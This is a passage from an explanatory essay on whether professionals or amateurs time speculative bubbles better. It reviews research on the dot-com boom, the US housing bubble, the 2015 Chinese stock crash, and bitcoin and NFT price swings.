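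Suppose informed traders find out at a steady rate over ten months that the shares are overpriced, each waits four months after finding out before selling, and the bubble bursts once 30% of them have sold. The first 30% have found out by the end of month three and have sold by the end of month seven, when the price collapses. A trader who found out in month two sells in month six, before the collapse. Another, who found out in month five, planned to sell in month nine and still holds the shares when the price falls. A third, who would have found out in month eight, also holds them, unaware that they are overpriced.

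If everyone knew the date on which the overpricing began, the bubble would never start, because each trader would try to sell slightly before the others, who would expect this and sell earlier still. The bubble survives because traders are uncertain about when the others will sell. News that everyone sees can therefore cause a crash even if it contains little information, because it gives traders a signal to sell at the same time.

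Levin (2006), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a set of lecture notes on the model, derives the rule for when to sell. A trader should hold on until

chance of a crash > excess growth ÷ size of the crash,

where the chance and the growth both refer to the same short period, and excess growth means the rise in price beyond what the money would earn in a safe investment. The left side of the rule matters because waiting exposes the trader to a crash, and the right side because selling gives up further gains.

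Take a share that costs $100 and rises 5% a month more than a safe investment, and suppose that a crash would halve its price. Waiting another month brings about $5 if the price holds and costs about $50 if it crashes. If the chance of a crash that month is 4%, the expected loss is $2, so it pays to stay. At 10% the expected loss is $5, equal to the gain, and above 10% the trader should sell. (Strictly, the rule applies to very short periods. Over a whole month the trader earns the $5 only if there is no crash, which lowers the threshold to about 9%.)

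If the chance of a crash stayed at 5% a month, the chance of a crash within a year would be about 46%, yet a trader following the rule would still hold the share. Someone can therefore believe that a crash within a year is almost as likely as not, say so in public, and sensibly go on buying. This is one reason holdings are a poor guide to what professionals expect. Faster growth raises the threshold for selling, and a larger expected crash lowers it. With 5% growth and an expected fall of 80%, the threshold drops to just over 6%.

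Griffin and colleagues consider the model the best fit for their evidence because institutions bought during the boom and then sold at about the same time in March 2000. The hedge funds' record fits it too. But simple trend-following would produce much the same trades, and Brunnermeier and Nagel describe their work as closer to a clinical study than to a formal test of theories.

The model is also weaker evidence that professionals can predict tops than it may seem. Its informed traders do not know when the top will come, and only the fraction needed to burst the bubble can sell before it bursts. In the example above, 70% of them fail to get out in time. The model also does not show whether amateurs have worse foresight, because it assumes that some investors are over-optimistic without specifying who they are.

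### Younger and older fund managers

Some of those over-optimistic investors may have been professionals. *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* (Greenwood and Nagel, 2008) compared US mutual fund managers of different ages, using age as a rough measure of experience. The sample covered 1,042 funds that existed at the end of 1997. It excluded index funds and single-sector funds, whose managers had little choice about how much technology to own.

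At the start of 1998, managers aged 35 or under held slightly less technology than others running the same type of fund, but by the peak they held considerably more. Among funds of the same type in March 2000, the price-to-sales ratio of a fund's shares was about 1.5% lower for each additional year of the manager's age. That estimate implies that the shares in a 30-year-old's fund were about 35% more expensive, relative to sales, than those in a 50-year-old's.

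The younger managers seem to have expected recent price changes to continue. They bought more technology shares after quarters when the sector had done well and reduced their holdings after quarters when it had done badly, while older managers did not. Greenwood and Nagel found that a general habit of buying whatever had gone up, in any industry, did not explain the difference.

Younger managers did not choose better technology companies, which suggests that they did not understand the internet better than older managers. Their funds beat comparable funds until March 2000 and then fell behind, roughly cancelling out the earlier lead. The evidence also does not fit the theory that young managers copy their colleagues to protect their careers, because copying would have kept their funds close to the average for their type.

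These managers had professional training, access to company research and full-time jobs watching the market, yet they behaved much as people expect amateurs to. The hedge funds also held a lot of technology shares, but they cut back in time to avoid the worst of the fall. Experience may therefore matter more than whether someone invests for a living. This evidence comes from a single bubble, though, and age is an imperfect measure of experience. Younger managers may also differ from older ones in their ambitions or their willingness to take risks. If experience does matter more, a retail investor who had lived through the crash of 1987 might have been better prepared than a fund manager who started work in 1995, but Greenwood and Nagel did not have the data to compare them.

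Retail investors made the younger managers' mistakes more expensive. They put about $30 billion more into these managers' funds than the funds would have received if they had grown at the same rate as others of their type. Together with rising prices, this increased the younger managers' share of the money in the sample from about 10% at the end of 1997 to about 20% in March 2000. The extra money arrived throughout the boom, so it did not clearly signal when the top would come. But so much of it arrived late that retail investors had far more invested during the fall than during the rise.

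## American housing, 2003 to 2007

House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% over the next five years. Banks securitised many of the loans behind the boom, bundling thousands of mortgages into bonds that they sold to investors. People who worked in securitisation knew more about mortgages than almost anyone, and most of them owned homes. Unlike the fund records from the technology boom, their house purchases show what professionals did with their own money.

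### The homes of mortgage professionals

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) picked 400 mid-level managers, such as traders and vice presidents at banks, lenders and hedge funds, from the list of people who registered for a securitisation conference in January 2006. They compared them with 400 analysts who covered shares outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. The analysts worked at similar firms and also earned bonuses, while the lawyers were well paid but had no inside knowledge. The researchers then used public records of deeds, mortgages and property taxes to find which homes each person had owned from 2000 to 2010.

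Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. Few people will move their family into a rented flat because they expect prices to fall, but they can easily put off buying a second home or moving to a more expensive home. Those decisions are therefore the best evidence of what managers expected.

| | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
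|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2004 to 2006, per 100 homeowners | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Second homes bought and moves to more expensive homes, 2004 to 2006, per 100 homeowners | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| Return on homes and cash, 2000 to 2010 | 32.8% | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| Return if they had kept their original homes and never traded | 36.6% | 36.9% | 37.7% |

The managers did not sell early, and they bought more than the other groups. The gap between them and the analysts was largest in 2005, when it was unlikely to be due to chance. It was also wider in Southern California than in New York, although California had the bigger bubble and the danger there should have been easier to see. However, the California comparison included only 52 people.

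The returns in the table assume that everyone started with enough cash to pay for all their later purchases, so differences in borrowing do not affect them. Trading lowered the managers' returns by 3.8 percentage points compared with doing nothing, and lowered each of the other groups' returns by 2.0 points. After adjustment for age, the managers' shortfall was statistically significant against the analysts but not against the lawyers. The managers got no visible benefit from their inside knowledge.

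Managers who created and sold mortgage bonds lost 7.2 points by trading, while those who bought the bonds lost 1.6. One would expect the opposite if the sellers had known that the housing market was about to collapse.

The managers did sell somewhat more than the other groups in 2007 and 2008. The difference came mainly from managers who had lost their jobs, so it is not good evidence of a late attempt to get out of the market.

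The managers may also have bought homes because they had become richer. The average income on their mortgage applications rose 37% between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16% for the analysts. But people who expected a crash in their own industry should have treated that income as temporary and bought cheaper homes relative to their pay. The managers instead paid an average of 3.4 times their income during the boom, up slightly from 3.2 times before it.

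A 2012 draft of the study also covered real estate lawyers, who did better with their homes than the managers did. This hints that knowing about property sales was more useful than knowing about mortgage bonds, though the published comparison leaves these lawyers out.

### What home buyers expected

In *What Have They Been Thinking?*, Case, Shiller and Thompson (2012) sent questionnaires every spring from 2003 to recent homebuyers in four counties in or near Boston, Milwaukee, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The answers from Orange County, near Los Angeles, show how buyers' expectations compared with what happened.

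| Spring of | Expected rise over the next year | Actual change over the next year | Expected yearly rise over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 9.4% | 31.1% | 11.5% |
| 2004 | 13.1% | 18.5% | 17.4% |
| 2005 | 8.7% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| 2006 | 6.0% | −3.3% | 9.5% |
| 2007 | −0.1% | −24.3% | 12.2% |

Buyers underestimated the boom and then underestimated the bust. Their one-year forecasts were mostly a cautious form of extrapolation, which means expecting recent price changes to continue. Across the four counties, the average answer was close to

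expected rise = 3.7% + 0.23 × last year's rise.

After a 20% rise, this rule predicts a further rise of 8.3%. It predicts a fall only if prices have already dropped more than 16% in a year, so anyone using it would miss every top. Buyers' actual answers contained some additional information about future prices, but not enough to predict the downturn. In spring 2006, buyers in all four counties still expected prices to rise over the next year, even in the Boston area, where prices had peaked the previous September.

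The ten-year forecasts look much more extreme. At 17.4% a year, a $500,000 home would be worth about $2.5 million after ten years. In a comment published with the survey, the economist David Laibson argued that many people had mistakenly given the total rise over ten years instead of the yearly rate. Suppose everyone expects 3% a year, but a quarter of them answer 30%. The average answer is then 9.75%, more than three times what anyone believes. Shiller replied that the question had stayed the same, so changes in the answers from year to year were still informative.

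If so, long-run optimism peaked in 2004, about two years before the top. An Orange County owner who sold then would have missed a further 36% rise by spring 2006. Optimism later fell while prices were still rising, which may reflect growing doubt about the boom. American web searches for "housing bubble" peaked in August 2005, a month before prices in Boston and about a year before prices in Orange County. Case and colleagues think this change in public opinion helped end the boom, so it may have been partly a cause of the top and not just a forecast of it.

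The survey is seriously limited as a test of amateurs because it reached only people who had just bought homes. It missed people who expected a crash and kept renting.

### What economists and bankers forecast

In *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, Gerardi, Foote and Willen (2010) reviewed what professional economists wrote during the boom. They found a few pessimists, a group of confident optimists, and a larger group who would not commit themselves.

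Much of the argument was about how to value a house. A common approach compares its price with the rent it could earn:

fair price = yearly rent ÷ yearly cost of owning, as a share of the price.

The cost of owning a house includes interest, taxes and upkeep, minus the expected rise in the house's value. If a house would rent for $12,000 a year and owning it costs 5% of its price annually, it is worth $240,000. At 4% it is worth $300,000. A one-percentage-point change in the assumed interest rate or price growth can therefore move the fair price by a quarter, which helps explain how competent people could disagree about the same market.

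Using this method, Himmelberg, Mayer and Sinai found little evidence of a bubble at the end of 2004. Smith and Smith compared houses with similar rented ones in ten markets in 2006 and judged only one market clearly overpriced. Davis, Lehnert and Martin, who were in the undecided group, found that rents had fallen from at least 5% of house prices before 1995 to 3.5% by the end of 2006. But they said only that prices might fall by 3% a year if the ratio returned to normal by 2012.

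Standard theory gave economists a reason for caution. It holds that changes in asset prices are largely unpredictable, since investors would already have acted on any obvious mispricing. Gerardi and colleagues add that some economists may also have feared for their reputations or worried about alarming the markets.

The pessimists were right about the crash but often early. Dean Baker, an economist at a Washington research centre, warned of a national housing bubble in 2002. Prices in Orange County more than doubled between spring 2002 and spring 2006, and in 2012, after the crash, they were still 28% higher than at the time of his warning. An owner there who sold because of the warning would have avoided the crash but still done worse than one who kept the house, before counting rent and mortgage costs. Paul Krugman warned of a bubble in August 2005, much closer to the top, but his warning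 relied on the idea that bubbles form where building land is scarce. Some of the wildest price swings were in Phoenix and Las Vegas, which had plenty of land.

In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated losses on bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) under five scenarios. In the worst, which they gave a 5% chance, house prices fell 5% a year for three years and the mortgages behind the bonds lost 17% of their value. Prices actually fell about twice as fast and losses reached about 23%, according to Paul Willen's comment on the home-buyer survey.

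The five scenarios, weighted by probability, imply that Lehman's analysts expected prices to rise by about 5% a year. Home buyers that spring expected a rise of 6% to 10% over the next year, depending on the county. The analysts were a little more cautious and had thought carefully about what a crash would do, but they also expected prices to keep rising.

### House flippers and second-home buyers

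*Speculators and Middlemen* (Bayer, Geissler and colleagues, 2011) studies flippers, people who buy homes to resell, using records of every housing sale in the Los Angeles area from 1988 to 2009. Many novices began flipping during the boom. They earned little more than the general rise in prices and showed no ability to foresee where the market was going.

Other flippers worked as middlemen, buying well below the market price from people who needed to sell, and reselling above it. A later version of the study (2021) found that they operated in good times and bad, and that their advantage came from buying at low prices. They did not anticipate the crash any more than the speculators did. Suppose a middleman buys a $300,000 house for $265,000, while a speculator pays the full $300,000 for the one next door. If the market falls 10%, both houses are worth $270,000, so the middleman is still $5,000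 ahead and the speculator has lost $30,000. Someone who sees only the profits might conclude that the middleman had predicted the fall.

Bayer, Mangum and Roberts (2016) found in *Speculative Fever* that many novices started investing in housing because they saw others nearby doing it. Speculators entered throughout the boom, so their arrival was a sign of a boom but a poor guide to when it would end.

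Local knowledge also seems to have mattered. In *Misinformed Speculators and Mispricing in the Housing Market*, Chinco and Mayer (2014) used deeds to follow people who bought second homes in cities such as Phoenix, Las Vegas and Miami. They found that out-of-town buyers timed their sales worse than local second-home buyers. Out-of-town buyers also pushed up prices. When their share of a city's sales rose by 10 percentage points, house prices rose by about 6 points more, according to NBER's *Local Knowledge Matters for Real Estate Investors*. Neither group necessarily worked in property, so this mainly compares amateurs with each other.

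### John Paulson and Michael Burry

A few professionals did bet on the collapse and made fortunes. Hedge fund manager John Paulson and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini noticed that house prices had risen much faster than inflation since 2000 and would have to drop almost 40% to return to their earlier trend. In 2006 they bet heavily against subprime mortgages. Michael Burry, a doctor turned hedge fund manager, started making similar bets in 2005 and had to restrict his clients' withdrawals while he waited for the bets to pay off.

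Paulson and Burry both bet on the crash with credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly premium and is paid if the bond defaults. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to insure $100 million of bonds. A buyer who is three years early loses $3 million in premiums, whereas someone who sold technology shares short in 1999 could lose more than the original stake. Paulson and Burry therefore had to be right that a crash was coming, but needed only a rough idea of when.

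Paulson and Pellegrini deserve credit for acting on their analysis when most of their profession disagreed, but their good result does not show that their argument was sound. Gerardi and colleagues say the argument would have earned "a zero on an undergraduate finance exam", because prices do not have to return to an old trend.

Their success is also weak evidence about professionals in general. As with Hoare's Bank in 1720, people remember the winners, and hardly anyone writes about managers who made the same bet too early and gave up. The people who sold Paulson and Burry their insurance, and lost money on it, were mostly professionals too.

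### Mistaken beliefs or bad incentives

There are two main explanations of why so many professionals were caught. One blames incentives. On this view, bankers knew the loans were bad but kept selling them because they earned fees and bonuses at once, while others would bear the losses. Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012) summarises a version of this argument, in which financial firms exploited investors' and borrowers' lack of information, and this was the critical cause of the bubble. The other explanation is that most of the people involved simply expected house prices to go on rising. Foote, Gerardi and Willen take this view in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*

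Banks' losses offer some support for the second explanation. By June 2008 Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on mortgages and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion, which would be surprising if they had known what they were selling. But traders can collect bonuses for years and leave shareholders with the losses after a crash, so a bank's losses do not show what its staff believed.

The managers' own homes are better evidence of what they believed, because their bonuses didn't depend on whether they bought a bigger house in 2005. If they had knowingly been selling bad bonds ahead of a crash, they would have had good reason to protect themselves. On average they did not, so mistaken beliefs explain their purchases better than bad incentives do.

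That conclusion has limits. A manager could have known that particular loans to poor borrowers would fail without expecting prices to fall in their own expensive suburb. Cheng and colleagues could not see people's other investments, so some people may have bet against housing elsewhere, although the researchers note that doing so was difficult and costly. Their sample comes from a 2006 conference, so it leaves out anyone who had foreseen trouble and already left the business.

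Incentives may also have shaped the managers' beliefs. Someone whose salary, colleagues and career all depend on rising house prices may find it easy to believe sincerely that prices will keep rising, and buy a second home as a result. The housing records can show that the managers were not protecting themselves from a crash, but not why they failed to expect one.

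## Chinese shares, 2014 and 2015

The studies of technology shares and American housing each followed only part of the market. *Wealth redistribution in bubbles and crashes* (An, Lou and Shi, 2022) used daily records of all of the roughly 40 million accounts on the Shanghai Stock Exchange to work out who gained and who lost during the Chinese boom of 2014 and 2015.

The exchange's main index stood at 2,050 on 1 July 2014 and peaked at 5,166 on 12 June 2015, a rise of 152%. It fell to 2,927 by 26 August and recovered to 3,539 by the end of the year. At the end of January 2016 it was at 2,738, or 47% below the peak, according to Chen, Liang and Shi (2022), in *What Drives Stock Prices in a Bubble?*

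### Borrowed money and new accounts

Investors borrowed heavily to buy shares. *The Drivers and Implications of Retail Margin Trading* (Bian, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that brokers' loans for this purpose grew from 0.4 trillion yuan in June 2014 to 2.2 trillion yuan a year later. Online platforms outside the regulated system lent perhaps another 1 trillion yuan, often at annual interest rates above 25%. The average platform account held shares and cash worth 6.4 times the investor's own money.

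Even a small fall in prices could make an investor lose control of such an account. A typical platform lender took over an account once its assets exceeded 11 times the investor's own money. Suppose an investor puts in 100 yuan, borrows 540 and buys 640 yuan of shares. If the shares fall by just over 7%, to 594 yuan, the investor's own money shrinks to 54 yuan and the account reaches that limit. The lender can then sell the shares, which pushes prices down and brings other accounts closer to their limits.

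On 12 June, the day of the peak, the regulator published draft rules that banned new platform accounts of this kind. The crash began on the next trading day. NBER's *Leverage, Fire Sales, and the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Crash* summarises a study that concluded that the regulations triggered the crash. If so, predicting the exact date of the top meant predicting a government announcement. An investor could still have seen that so much debt made the market fragile.

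Investors opened more than 200,000 stock accounts a day in March 2015, up from about 30,000 a year earlier, according to *Chinese stock markets heat up* (2015) from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland. More than two-thirds of new investors had not finished high school, according to a survey cited in China Daily's *Amateur investors continue to fuel 'world-beating' equity frenzy* (2015). Openings then reached a record 3.26 million in a single week in April (Yu, *Stock accounts hit fresh high in bull market*, 2015). That figure overstates the number of new investors, because from 13 April each investor could hold up to 20 accounts instead of one (Caixin, *Investors Allowed to Open Multiple Accounts for A-Share Trading*, 2015).

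The April record for account openings worked fairly well as a contrarian indicator. The index closed that week at 4,287, according to Xinhua's *New stock accounts surged over 400% in Q1* (2015). Someone who sold then would have missed a further 20% rise, but the index ended the year 17% below their selling price. The record could not be used to date the top, though. Account openings had already set a record in late March, and 4.1 million new investors entered the Shanghai market in June, 71 times the number in June 2014, by Chen and colleagues' count.

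### From small accounts to large ones

An and colleagues sorted households by the highest value of their account in the year before July 2014, so that profits during the boom could not move an existing account into a higher group. Accounts under 500,000 yuan (about $80,000) made up 85% of the total and those over 10 million yuan 0.5%, but the two groups started with similar amounts in shares, 880 billion and 808 billion yuan respectively.

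The researchers then measured what each group gained or lost by trading, compared with keeping its original shares:

trading gain = sum of (money moved into shares × return from that day to the end of 2015),

where money taken out counts as a negative amount.

Suppose a small investor and a large one each own 10 shares priced at 100 yuan. When the price reaches 125, the small investor sells 4 shares to the large one for 500 yuan. At 200, the small investor buys them back for 800 yuan, and the price then falls to 150. The large investor made 100 yuan by buying before a 20% rise and avoided losing 200 yuan by selling before a 25% fall, so trading moved 300 yuan from the small investor to the large one. But simply holding the original 10 shares would have earned each investor 500 yuan, so the small investor still ends up 200 yuan ahead.

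The table gives the actual results in billions of yuan. The last column shows what each group would have gained or lost if every yuan it moved had earned the market return.

| Account size in yuan | Share of household accounts | Net buying before the peak | Net buying after the peak | Trading gain | Trading gain if all shares had followed the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500,000 | 85% | −128 | 32 | −250 | −118 |
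| 500,000 to 3 million | 12.5% | 280 | −137 | −42 | −28 |
| 3 million to 10 million | 2% | 282 | −196 | 44 | 16 |
| Over 10 million | 0.5% | 709 | −473 | 254 | 84 |
| All households | 100% | 1,142 | −775 | 7 | −46 |
| Institutions | | 78 | 138 | 252 | 65 |

The smallest accounts lost 28% of their starting value by trading, and the largest gained 31%. These transfers were far bigger than in the calmer market between 2012 and mid-2014, when the largest accounts gained at most 8 billion yuan from trading in any 18-month period that An and colleagues examined.

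Institutions made 252 billion yuan, and the largest private accounts gained as much from about half the starting investment. Households as a whole roughly broke even on their trading because smaller accounts lost about as much as the largest ones gained. A study that compared only retail investors with institutions would have missed this transfer, and professionals would have looked like the clear winners. Mutual funds, which employ full-time managers, gained only 38 billion yuan, and just 2 billion of that came from moving money in and out of the market.

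Account size therefore separated winners from losers better than the labels "retail" and "institutional" did, but it is not clear why. Wealthy people may have more experience, better information or easier access to credit. Some of those with more than 10 million yuan in shares may also trade full-time, in which case they are not really casual investors.

The smallest accounts still made money as a group. They started with 880 billion yuan, took out 96 billion more than they put in, and ended with shares worth 1,414 billion, a gain of about 630 billion. They would have made 250 billion more without trading.

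People who joined during the boom had no earlier gains to offset any losses. New accounts under 500,000 yuan lost 89 billion yuan, while new accounts over 10 million gained 74 billion, according to the *Online Appendix to Wealth Redistribution in Bubbles and Crashes* (An, Lou and Shi, 2021). This comparison may overstate how well the large newcomers did, because the researchers sorted new accounts by their highest value in the half-year they opened. Early profits could therefore have moved a lucky newcomer into a higher group.

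### Timing the market and choosing shares

The last column of the table separates moving in and out of the market from choosing shares. If the large investor in the example bought 500 yuan of shares that rose 20% while the market rose 10%, 50 yuan of the gain would come from being in the market and 50 from choosing those shares. By this method, about 100 billion yuan of the transfer, or 40%, came from moving in and out of the market, and the other 60% came from choosing shares.

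An and colleagues attribute about half of the 100 billion yuan to the largest accounts having more money in shares throughout the 18 months, when the market rose overall. That leaves roughly 50 billion yuan, a fifth of the total, for differences in timing.

Most of that difference came from small investors timing the market badly. The smallest accounts lost about 0.021% a day through poor timing, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The largest gained 0.005% a day, which could easily be due to chance. The largest accounts did not leave before the top. On the day of the peak they owned 34% of shares held by households, up from 26.5% at the start, and they sold mostly after prices had begun to fall. Like the institutions in March 2000, they reacted quickly to the fall rather than predicting it.

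Simple trading rules do not explain much of the pattern either. According to the appendix, rules that respond in proportion to recent returns, including basic trend-following, account for only about 10% of the 100 billion yuan.

Small investors with accounts under 500,000 yuan that already existed in July 2014 sold 481 billion yuan more in shares than they bought before the peak. Judged only by who sold before the fall, they did better than the rich. But many of them sold much too early. Even if all their shares had followed the market, their trading would have cost them 72 billion yuan compared with holding on, because much of their selling was at prices below those at the end of 2015. Newcomers with small accounts bought 352 billion yuan of shares in the same months before the peak.

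Timing seems to have varied with an account's age as well as its size. Among accounts that existed before the boom, An and colleagues' measure of timing was slightly positive for every size group, though these results could be due to chance. Among new accounts, it was clearly negative for every group, even the largest. This is consistent with experience improving timing, but part of the difference arises because someone who opens an account late in a boom can only buy late. Some of the new accounts may also have belonged to experienced investors who opened a second account after the rule change in April.

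The largest accounts showed more skill in choosing shares. In the week after they bought a share unusually heavily, it returned about 0.44 percentage points more than otherwise, compared with 0.48 points less after unusually heavy buying by the smallest accounts. These small differences added up because households replaced their entire holdings nearly 18 times a year on average. The largest accounts did not gain by trading more often, since each group's proportion of the trading was close to its proportion of the money.

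They succeeded partly because they tended to buy shares that had just fallen and sell those that had just risen, while the smallest accounts did the opposite. They also tended to buy companies shortly before good earnings news, which suggests that they had better information or understood it better. Neither advantage required them to know when the boom would end.

### The shares that rose and fell most

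Small investors and newcomers were especially keen on the shares with the most extreme price swings. In a study presented at the 2023 meeting of the American Economic Association, Chen and colleagues examined 904 companies and identified 157 whose shares had an unusually large boom and bust, after adjusting for market-wide movements. These companies tended to be smaller, younger and less profitable than others. In the first half of 2015, retail investors' net purchases of these shares reached 25% of their June 2014 value, and institutions were the sellers.

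Wuhan Iron and Steel and Baoshan Iron and Steel both made steel, but retail investors owned a larger share of Wuhan. By mid-2015 Wuhan's shares had gained over 80% beyond what the market's rise would explain, and they then lost almost all of that extra gain. Baoshan's shares moved almost in line with the market.

Chen and colleagues modelled each group's demand for shares to estimate what would have happened without the newcomers. They found that people who entered the market in the first half of 2015 accounted for 43% of the differences in returns between companies in those months. Without them, the 157 shares would have started falling early in the year because existing investors were selling. The shares' total gain at the peak would have been half as large.

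If newcomers are holding prices up, prices become vulnerable once the supply of newcomers runs out, which is one reason amateur enthusiasm might mark a top. Chen and colleagues see their results as support for the shoeshine-boy story. But they chose the 157 shares because of what happened to them, including the crash. An investor watching newcomers buy in early 2015 could not have known which shares would end up in that group, or how many more newcomers would arrive.

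### Government buying

The government's attempts to stop the crash make it harder to judge anyone's trading after June. State-controlled accounts bought about 800 billion yuan of shares between 6 and 9 July. The authorities also banned company directors, major shareholders and managed funds from selling (Reserve Bank of Australia, *The Recent Decline in Chinese Equity Prices*, 2015). Institutions' net buying after the peak is poor evidence of what they expected, because some of them could not sell. To forecast prices, traders also had to guess what the government would do next. On 18 August, shares fell more than 6% amid speculation that the government might withdraw its support (BOFIT, *Turbulence continues on Chinese markets*, 2015).

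But state buying did not cause the transfer from small accounts to large ones. By 3 July, before the large state purchases began, the smallest accounts had already lost 204 billion yuan by trading and the largest had gained 237 billion. Relative to their starting holdings, the smallest accounts also lost about as much in shares the state did not buy as in those it bought most heavily.

The rescue may still have helped investors with the largest accounts keep their gains. Between the peak and the end of the year, they sold 473 billion yuan more than they bought, while state-owned companies bought 873 billion. Without a buyer of that size, these investors might have had to accept much lower prices, however quickly they reacted to the fall.

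## Crypto-assets and GameStop, 2017 to 2022

Bitcoin and other crypto-assets are digital tokens that move between owners on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows the time and size of every transfer and the addresses on both sides. In principle, anyone can use it to look up who sold near a top, whereas researchers needed the Shanghai exchange's private records to work out who gained and lost in 2015.

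The blockchain identifies traders only by address. One person can control many addresses, and an exchange can keep many customers' coins in a single one. Most trading on exchanges never reaches the blockchain, because the exchange just adjusts its customers' balances. Researchers therefore often guess who is an amateur from the size of a trade or holding, which is a poor guide. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) describes research on the $100,000 cutoff that bond market studies use to identify retail trades. That research found that about half of uninformed investors' trades were above the cutoff, and that sophisticated investors often placed small orders.

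### Who bought bitcoin, and when

In *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, Auer, Cornelli and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem by counting people instead of addresses. They tracked the use of more than 200 crypto exchange apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to June 2022. Bitcoin's price rose from $250 at the start of that period to a peak of $69,000 in November 2021. Over the same years, the average number of daily users grew from about 119,000 to 32.5 million, though someone with several apps counts more than once.

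The number of users tended to rise about two months after the price did. That suggests extrapolation, but new users also push up the price by buying, so the researchers looked for price falls that had other causes. In May 2021 China cracked down on bitcoin mining, the computing work that processes transactions. The price fell 39%, and the inflow of new users outside China dropped by 30%. In January 2022 unrest in Kazakhstan interrupted mining there. The price fell 19%, and the inflow elsewhere dropped by 15%. Rising prices therefore seem to attract newcomers. Newcomers also raised prices. In the researchers' statistical model, a 12% jump in users lifted the price by about 6% at once, and the effect disappeared after two months.

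A measure that trails the price by two months can't give much warning of a top. The biggest surges of new users came in late 2017 and early 2021. The first came near the end of a boom and would have worked as a contrarian indicator, but the second came many months before the peak of November 2021.

Most of the newcomers had probably lost money by late 2022. Auer and colleagues could not see anyone's trades, so they estimated the losses from the date each person downloaded an app. About 73% of users downloaded one when bitcoin cost more than $20,000. Bitcoin bought that day would have lost value by October 2022, when the price was below $20,000. If every user had bought $100 of bitcoin in the month of the download and in each month afterwards, 81% would have been losing money. The median user would have invested $900 and lost $431.

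These estimates show that amateurs bought late, but they depend heavily on the end date. Bitcoin first traded above $100,000 in December 2024, so anyone who bought at the 2021 peak and held would have been in profit by then. The estimates also leave out sales, so they miss any amateurs who bought in 2020 and sold before the price fell.

To see who was selling, Auer and colleagues sorted blockchain addresses by how much bitcoin they held. On days when the price rose 10%, total holdings grew by about 0.06% in addresses with less than one bitcoin and fell by about 0.24% in addresses with more than 100,000. The researchers interpreted this as early investors and insiders cashing out at the newcomers' expense. But their model, which also included other market conditions, explained less than 1% of the daily changes in either group's holdings. An address with 100,000 bitcoin holds $2 billion at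 $20,000 a coin, and many addresses that large belong to exchanges rather than single investors.

Patterns on the blockchain can also stop matching market cycles. Araujo dos Santos, Di Antonio and Javarone (2026), in *Persistent structural regimes in Bitcoin transactions relate to market cycles*, divided the weeks from 2012 to 2026 into two types based on the structure of bitcoin transactions, without using price data. In earlier cycles, the two types matched periods of rising and falling prices better than chance. But in the downturn under way when they wrote, the weeks remained the type that had previously gone with rising prices, so someone relying on the pattern to signal the top would have missed it.

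### One-day bubbles in digital collectibles

Non-fungible tokens, or NFTs, are unique digital items, such as pictures, with ownership recorded on a blockchain. They are unusually useful for studying timing because their sales also appear on the blockchain and their prices boomed and crashed hundreds of times. In *NFT Bubbles*, Barbon and Ranaldo (2023) followed 1.3 million addresses through about 15 million transactions on OpenSea, the largest NFT marketplace, between January 2021 and September 2022. They studied the 1,000 most traded collections, which are sets of related tokens, usually by the same artist.

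They adapted the test that Greenwood and colleagues had used for US industries, but measured price changes over hours instead of months. A collection had a run-up if its average price at least doubled within 24 hours, and a crash if the price then fell by more than 40% in the next 24 hours. About 52% of the 1,017 run-ups they found ended in a crash. Greenwood and colleagues had found almost exactly the same proportion for industries whose shares had doubled in two years.

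Barbon and Ranaldo called traders sophisticated if they had taken part in at least five earlier run-ups and averaged a profit of more than 25% in the last five. The label depends only on earlier events, so it does not use hindsight about the event in question. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) similarly picks successful traders by their profits in one period and tests what their presence predicts in the next. Past profits carried over to some extent. A trader whose profit in one run-up was 10 percentage points above average could expect to be about 2 points above average in the next.

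To measure timing, the researchers looked only at run-ups that crashed, and gave each trade a score based on how far it was from the peak, before or after:

score for a purchase = hours from the peak − 12

score for a sale = 12 − hours from the peak

If a trader buys once and sells once, the twelves cancel out, and the score is how many hours the purchase was from the peak minus how many hours the sale was from it. A trader who buys 20 hours before the peak and sells 2 hours before it scores 20 − 2 = 18. One who buys 3 hours before the peak and sells 10 hours after it scores 3 − 10 = −7. The measure is crude, because a sale two hours after the peak counts the same as one two hours before it, even if the price has already collapsed.

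The researchers then ranked the traders in each crash from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. The average rank was 0.497 for ordinary traders and 0.518 for sophisticated ones. With almost 215,000 scores in the sample, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But sophistication explained only about 0.1% of the variation in rank, and other factors, including luck, explained the rest.

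If one sophisticated trader and one ordinary trader are picked from the same crash, a difference of 0.021 in average rank means that the sophisticated trader will have the better score about 52 times in 100. That edge could be worth money to someone who trades constantly, but it would be almost impossible to notice in any one person's record. It would take about 2,300 such comparisons to distinguish it clearly from coin tossing, and the whole sample contains only about 530 crashes. Only about half of the edge comes from selling close to the peak, which is the part that most resembles calling a top.

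Part of this small edge may come from trading more often rather than from timing each trade better. The score adds up all of a person's trades, and sophisticated traders made 22 trades on average in the run-ups, compared with 3 for everyone else.

The sophisticated traders seem to have been better at choosing what to buy. When their share of the people trading in a run-up was 10 percentage points higher, a crash was about 4 points less likely, after allowing for other warning signs. Barbon and Ranaldo point out that these traders may have recognised and avoided the risky collections rather than prevented crashes. Similarly, the largest accounts in Shanghai showed more skill in picking shares than in timing the market.

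Some crashes were predictable from the price chart and basic trading data. Crashes were more likely when the price had been volatile, when most of the rise had come in the last 12 hours, and when few of the tokens were changing hands. These signs and the collection's age together explained about 21% of the variation in whether a run-up crashed. The figure rose to 24% with data on who was trading, how widely ownership was spread, and how much suspected fake trading had taken place.

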